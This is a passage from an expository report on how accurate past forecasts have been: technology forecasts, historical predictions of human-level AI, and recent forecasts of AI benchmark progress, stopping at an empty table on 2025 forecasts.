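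The book also had very little data on long lead times. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser explains that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock wrote it, and that its "long-term" category mostly meant three to five years. In a later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of his experts had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy had fallen toward chance without reaching it, a smaller drop than he had expected from that sentence.

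Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world events, has better data, but for much shorter periods. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy, a funder of his research, published a chart from one of the project's internal reports. On the chart's measure of accuracy, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in the tournament, were well above chance at about 375 days and about as accurate as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but he points out that questions closing within about a year can't show whether that decline happens.

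### Three studies of technology forecasts

The record of technology forecasts may be a closer comparison for AI than the record of forecasts about world politics. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the lead time made a statistically significant difference. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) quotes the success rates as 38–39% for lead times of up to ten years and 14% for eleven years or more.

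In those figures, a forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the year it named. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1990 for 2010 had a window from 2004 to 2016. Long-range forecasters therefore had more room for error and still did much worse. The team excluded lead times above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover forecasts for half a century ahead.

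Under this rule, a forecast can fail even if the event happened, because it happened at the wrong time. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. Events were as likely to happen later than predicted as earlier. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though the reasons were not clear from the data.

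Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, wrote a related report for the US Department of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) says that her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. The team could not build a model to predict a forecast's success from its attributes. Knowing a forecast's method and lead time improves the odds of picking a good one, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

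In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The panel judged about 45% of them accurate. The best forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

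Albright sorted the list into nine fields, and the results varied widely among them. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that forecasters could see where the trend was going because computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He says that anyone who had extended the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

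This comparison overstates the accuracy of forecasters in fast-moving fields. Kahn and Wiener predicted that things would exist by 2000, so a forecast counts as correct whether the thing arrived in 1970 or 1999. Rapid progress in computing would have made many of these forecasts come true even if Kahn and Wiener had badly underestimated its speed. The 80% is good evidence that they picked the right developments, but not that they could have predicted when each would arrive.

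Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to happen, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If they had given each innovation a 92.5% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

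The most favourable study, by Kott and Perconti, examined what writers in the 1990s expected of military technology in 2020. They took 81 statements from five publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

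### Why 14% and 76% do not contradict each other

Kott and Perconti conclude that long-range technology forecasts can be quite accurate, which seems hard to square with the 14% from Fye and colleagues. But the studies asked different questions:

| Study | Forecasts | Lead time | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology events | 11 years or more | event within 30% of the lead time around the stated year | 14% |
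| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | 33 years | average panel rating of "good" or better | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements on military technology | 20–30 years | a tested system, a product on sale or experimental use in any country, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010, and it arrived in 2003. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, because their window for a correct forecast opens in 2004. A panel that asked only whether the technology existed by 2010 would count it as a success. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks even if the technology existed in 2010 only as a single working system that no army had adopted.

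Kott and Perconti's 76% has other weaknesses. They threw out statements that were too vague to judge, and they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. They also had no baseline for comparison. By their own account, a major US weapons programme can take about two decades from concept to first use, so some of the systems of 2020 were probably already being designed when the forecasts were made. A well-informed officer could have scored well by listing them. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats and publishing their verdict two years before 2020. On balance, the study is decent evidence that informed people can name technologies that will become feasible, but weak evidence that they can predict when.

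Kott and Perconti cite another study in which the forecasts scored well. In 1981 researchers drew up 18 scenarios about mental health care, predicting that nine would happen in the next 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

Reviews of individual futurists disagree for much the same reasons. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reviewed predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. His 2022 essay, *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, reached the conclusion in its title. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed several well-known futurists and was much harsher. The two disagree partly because they chose different futurists and partly because vague predictions can be judged more or less generously. Asimov's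 1964 predictions for 2014 were highly praised in the press when that year arrived, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had measured their accuracy. The science-fiction writers seldom attached probabilities to their predictions, so even an agreed count of correct ones would not show whether they were overconfident or underconfident.

### Muehlhauser's case against the historical record

In 2019, Muehlhauser examined old forecasts to learn how much Open Philanthropy could rely on its own forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little from them, and most of his seven reasons concern how people made and recorded the old forecasts.

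Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging the accuracy of these forecasts. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

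A precise forecast may lack good data to check it against. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by the year 2000, but the sources that Muehlhauser's contractors found had no figures for 2000 itself. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or only words such as "likely", so nobody can test their calibration. Few studies had a baseline, and without one, a long list of correct forecasts may only mean that the forecaster picked easy questions.

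He also objects that many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because they had no reason to expect anyone to check their work. Studies that found one method better than another were seldom experiments, so the method that did better may have been used on easier questions. He adds that a funder deciding on a grant and a defence planner ask different questions, and it is hard to know how much one can learn from the other's record.

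Muehlhauser commissioned a study of only long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 of them. She treated every forecast as a prediction that something would happen for the first time around a given year. This led to some odd verdicts, and Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the results.

The 25-year results that Tetlock and colleagues published after Muehlhauser's essay meet several of these objections. The questions were precise, the forecasters gave probabilities, the scoring rewarded honest answers, and the team had baselines. They did not run an experiment on forecasting methods, however. Theirs is the best-designed long-range study, but it is about countries, so it provides little evidence about technology forecasts. The studies of technology have the flaws that Muehlhauser described.

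### What makes a distant quantity predictable?

The long-range forecasts that did well had several advantages, and only some of them carry over to the stages of AI.

One thing that helps long-range forecasts is a measured trend that has lasted a long time. This seems to have helped with computers in 1967, and it fits the finding that quantitative methods were best at predicting timing. AI has such trends in computing power, benchmark scores and task horizons, although METR's task-horizon data go back only to 2019. These trends are more useful for predicting a measurement than for predicting a stage. If the task-horizon trend continues, a forecaster can calculate when AI systems will reach a horizon of one month, but not whether a system with that horizon would be AGI. Forecasters of superintelligence have no trend to extend.

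Forecasters also do better when they understand what has to happen first. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be why experts had an advantage in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. The engineering steps toward a bomb are well known, and experts could see which governments were taking them, whereas political scientists have no comparable list for the break-up of a state. AI researchers know that more computing power has so far produced more capable systems, but they have no agreed list of what AGI requires, so forecasters can't tell how many steps remain.

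Slow change also helped the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose events that occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they expect accuracy to fall faster when such rates are unstable. AGI has no base rate, and AI has been changing quickly. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development are predicting that past rates will stop being a guide. They may be right, but then they can't use those rates, which are the simplest basis for a long-range forecast.

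The questions about nuclear weapons also passed the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what the terms meant. Most forecasts of AGI and superintelligence fail this test. A forecaster can pass it by naming a benchmark and a score, but is then predicting a benchmark result rather than the arrival of AGI or superintelligence.

The record supports forecasts of broad trends in AI more than forecasts that a specific event will happen on a specific date. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers everywhere by 2000, and a similar forecast that AI will be far more capable and more widely used in 20 years is of a kind that has often come true. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2045 resembles the dated forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored. About one in seven of those made more than ten years ahead succeeded.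 That rate may be too high for superintelligence forecasts, because the forecasts in the study named events that someone could later check.

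## What became of past predictions of human-level AI?

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI, roughly what people now call AGI. Many of those dates have passed, and all the ones in the twentieth century were too early. But fewer researchers made such forecasts than many people assume, and the best-known study of these forecasts contains an error that undermines one of its main findings.

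### Simon, Minsky and Good

The most famous early forecasts come from a talk that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), states that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no year.

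They did give dates for narrower achievements, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would write music that critics took seriously. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote another forecast, that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Psychologists and mathematicians criticized the talk heavily.

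| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | "within a generation" | missed |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it): a machine has average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | missed |
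| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine exists | 1984–2004 | missed |

The chess forecast came true about 30 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Some early researchers had believed that a program that played great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess.

Writers usually give 1965 as the date of Simon's prediction that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This context changes the economic forecast more than the technical one. People can have a comparative advantage in work that machines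 can also do, so Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of still failed.

Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as able to explore the moon for months. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981.

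Good's forecasts are better documented, and his predicted date moved later over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10", with a central date 16 years later than the one he gave in 1962.

### How many researchers shared the optimism?

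Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no forecast of this kind. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, but some did. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computers was static. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

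The best evidence of wider opinion is a survey of British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports when they expected machines to reach adult human level: nobody chose five years, one person chose ten years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years.

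Almost three quarters of the 63 respondents chose 50 years or more. Some of them may have had 30 or 40 years in mind, because the survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. (AI Impacts is a research project that collects and analyses AI forecasts.) The 17 people who chose 20 years or less were wrong, and the 26 who chose more than 50, the largest group, were right unless the systems of 2022 count as human-level.

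The boom of the early 1980s also has a mostly undeserved reputation for predictions of human-level AI. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow problem. One of them, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to warn that inflated expectations could end in a collapse.

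### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists. The RAND Corporation had hired him to evaluate its AI programme, led by Simon and Allen Newell. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus traced the optimism about AI to early successes with simple tasks and a belief that harder tasks differ only in complexity. If that belief is wrong, success with simple tasks does not show that researchers are on the way to general intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the mistake of assuming that it does the "first-step fallacy".

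Dreyfus also named three things that people do and that he thought the programs left out:

- They stay aware of things at the edge of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness.
- They tell essential features from accidental ones.
- They tolerate ambiguity.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought only two could be done without these abilities. He expected major progress on the other two to require "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

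Muehlhauser had expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers of the time mostly wrote explicit rules, and their programs worked on carefully simplified problems but not on messier ones. The later breakthroughs in translation and image recognition came from neural networks, which learn from examples. Shannon had suspected in 1961 that such tasks might need a machine in which groups of components work together and no single component has an easily described function.

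Machines have since done much of what Dreyfus doubted. Wollowski's *Alchemy and AI* (2024) lists four areas in which Dreyfus thought AI had stalled: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judges that by 2024 neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. In 2026, AI companies reported that their systems had produced new mathematical proofs, which seems to weaken that exception.

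Dreyfus also tried to explain why machines could play checkers but not chess. The AI researcher Seymour Papert called the explanation a muddle in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay on the website Daily Papert. Deep Blue supports Papert on this point, because it won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, without anything like fringe consciousness. But its victory also supports Dreyfus's broader objection, because mastering chess did not bring general intelligence.

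Today's neural networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong if his argument was about the hardware. Muehlhauser thinks he usually meant digital computers running the rule-based programs of the day, and on that reading he was much closer to right. His argument gave people in 1965 good reason to distrust Simon's 20-year forecast, but they couldn't use it to tell whether the right figure was 40 years or 400.

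### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined the forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year by the following rules:

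- For a range of dates, he took the midpoint.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a date attached to something below or above human level, he took the date as it stood.

Some statements needed a judgement call because a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range that starts today or a single date 30 years away. AI Impacts later noted that two people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but this method could place them 50 years apart.

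Predictions of human-level AI disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. Forecasters most often predicted that it would arrive 16 to 25 years after they wrote. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones and from past failures.

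The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset did not record whether a forecaster was an expert. The comparison had instead counted as expert the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that they rested on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups because each gave reasons for one prediction but not for another. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Their data do not show whether experts are better than other people at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

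Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. The results appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups no longer look alike. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remains in every group except the last.

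AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and by adding some missing forecasts, which left 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the forecasts from before 2000 put human-level AI about as far ahead as the later ones did. The exceptions are the six from before 1980, which all gave less than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be about 1.6% (0.5⁶). The founders of the field who published dates seem to have been unusually optimistic.

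### Why early dates are more likely to reach the public

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to work on it. Among predictions made since 2000 in the cleaned dataset, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats this gap of roughly two decades as an upper limit on the bias between the two groups. Some of the gap could be because AGI researchers know more about the subject.

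Early predictions are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher who collects forecasts will record their dates, but those who expect it later may leave it out. Surveys avoid much of this problem because all respondents answer the same question. Median dates in surveys were up to about a decade later than those in public statements.

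Another suspected bias is the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict a technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. It goes back to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, who collected predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She reportedly found that each forecaster's date fell around that person's seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the data no longer exist, so nobody can check her finding.

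The evidence that people fit their forecasts of human-level AI to their own lifetimes is weak. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of it. If people did this, older forecasters should also have expected AI much sooner than younger ones, but in the cleaned dataset age and the predicted wait had almost no correlation (−0.017). Such a bias could still affect forecasts of mind uploading or a singularity, since those events might save the forecaster from dying.

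### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala quoted him in 2012 as calling the prediction "key (and consistent)". He has a public bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

Nobody can score the 2029 forecast yet, but more recent forecasts have moved closer to it. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, though the median in the latest large survey they cite is 2047. This makes 2029 look less eccentric than it once did, although all of these forecasts could be wrong.

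Even a success would be hard to interpret. A machine might pass as human in a short conversation but fail in a long one, or fool ordinary judges but not specialists. It might also pass without being able to do much of the work that definitions of AGI require. When dozens of people publish dates spread over a century, one of them is likely to be close by luck. Kurzweil's reasoning would deserve more credit if his other dated forecasts had also done well.

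### What a failed date implies about the next one

More recent predictions have also missed their dates. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 forecast that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which had not happened by 2021. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people whose predictions about AI or automation came with a date and had failed by August 2026. All but one of them had expected developments too early.

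That ratio does not prove that AI forecasters are too optimistic, because much of it follows from when forecasts can be checked. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only turn out to be too early. A forecast of 2150 may be wrong by a century, but nobody will find out for a long time. The list would look just as one-sided the day before human-level AI arrived. Keenable also selected only failed forecasts, so the list cannot show how often forecasters succeed.

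Armstrong and Sotala ran into a related problem when they compared failed predictions with all predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict AI in ten years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By the end of 2010, 60 of these 120 predictions have failed. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions are. People made the same mix of predictions each time, but the failures have shorter timelines on average because short predictions expire first. AI Impacts therefore rejects the argument that recent forecasts must be flawed because they resemble the failed ones.

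Repeatedly predicting that AGI is about 20 years away isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose someone gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in any year. The median wait T then satisfies (1 − 0.03)^T = 0.5, so T is about 23 years. If ten years pass without AGI and nothing the person learned in that time has changed the 3% estimate, the median wait is still 23 years. AI Impacts considers the similarity of older and newer forecasts some evidence that people ignore what is happening in the field, though weaker evidence than it seems.

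The failure of Good's 1978 forecast can lower how much trust a new forecast deserves if the forecaster reasons as Good did. It can't help anyone choose between 2035 and 2085 as the date for AGI, because it would have failed in either case. Good offered 1978 as a guess, and Simon relied on the rapid progress of early programs. A forecaster who does either today is using a method that has failed before, while one who gives a wide range and explains what would change it avoids at least part of the problem.

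Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether AGI needs only a lot of work that people already know how to do, or also new ideas. People can often estimate how long the known work will take, but they are bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasters have assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new ideas were needed. A forecaster who extends a trend in task horizons to a date for AGI makes a similar assumption. That assumption could be correct despite the earlier failed predictions, but the trend can't prove it.

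In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts judged forecasts of human-level AI to be less reliable than many other kinds, but still potentially fairly informative as a group. It also judged that they were probably too early, by something on the order of decades. AI Impacts estimated this bias by comparing groups of forecasters with one another, because there was no arrival date to compare the forecasts with. Adding 20 years to every new forecast would therefore treat a rough estimate of bias as a measured error.

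## How accurate have forecasts of near-term AI progress been?

People can now compare many short-range forecasts with what AI systems did. Forecasters have mostly underestimated language models and overestimated both robots and some changes at work. Their record also gives a first indication of whether skill at short-range forecasting extends to forecasting the later stages of AI development.

### The milestones of 2016

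In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The team asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, and at least 24 people answered each question. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get a median date for each milestone.

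| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | missed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | missed; DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in 2019 but not the very top |
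| Write a history essay that would get high grades at school | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | AI systems reached gold level in a similar contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | AI companies reported major new proofs in 2026 |

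The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reviewed the milestones in 2023 and judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated overall. Progress had been slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming.

The largest errors are in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast for AI matching the best Putnam entrants was 2050, about 24 years later than their forecast for AI writing a good school essay. That date now looks far too late, because AI has achieved a gold-level result in the Mathematical Olympiad, which, like the Putnam, sets problems with known solutions. The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, so this result does not prove that AI could match the best Putnam entrants.

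Some milestones are hard to score because respondents were asked when they would become feasible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later version of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that a task was feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, a laundry robot might have been feasible in 2022 even though nobody had built one. That is unlikely, since researchers in 2023 still expected the milestone to come later, but nobody can rule it out.

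The researchers who took the second survey, in mid-2022, made less accurate forecasts than those surveyed in 2016. They expected AI to need several more years to handle the essays and open-ended questions, but within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023, the median dates for the 32 milestones had moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 had moved later.

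### Steinhardt's contest

Test scores leave less room for argument. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results:

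| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams up to professional level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2: recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10: recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far outside the range that the forecasters considered likely. In 2021 the best system had scored only 6.9% on MATH, and the benchmark's creators had warned that scores were rising very slowly as models grew. Anyone who extrapolated from that trend would not have expected the next record, 50.3%, set by Google's Minerva model.

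Google released that result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had done so a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked too high instead of far too low. A score from a single date is therefore a noisy measure of the forecasters' skill. Their 2025 forecast of a little over 50% does not have this problem, because AI reached that level three years early.

Poor tools can explain only part of the error. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result without this limit. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, with no limit on the range. The group gave only about a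 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% even by then.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had found the forecasters' predictions for MATH surprisingly bold, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. But few researchers had published predictions he could check.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. For MATH, he had listed several improvements that could plausibly add 14 percentage points together. Most of them happened, and the score rose by nearly 20 points, to 69.6%. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data,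 which also raises their scores.

The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt, and Hypermind's forecasters did worse. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two already published models would give 74.2%. This comparison covers only two questions. In its own broader analysis, Metaculus reports that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and disputes a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no questions were close to chance.

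### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over four months in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. The participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them concern what AI systems could do:

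| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible. Four surprises are stronger evidence about calibration than one, which proves little. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500.

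The four outcomes were not independent, because a better language model tends to score higher on all four tests. But the chance of all four happening cannot exceed the lowest probability a group gave to any one of them, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

Both groups made the opposite error about some other technologies, expecting more progress than occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

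Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and subject-matter experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

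Discussion may have made one of the tournament's AI forecasts worse. Experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the tournament's data found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters, whose good record was in forecasting world politics.

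### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on several benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and most were early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

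| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
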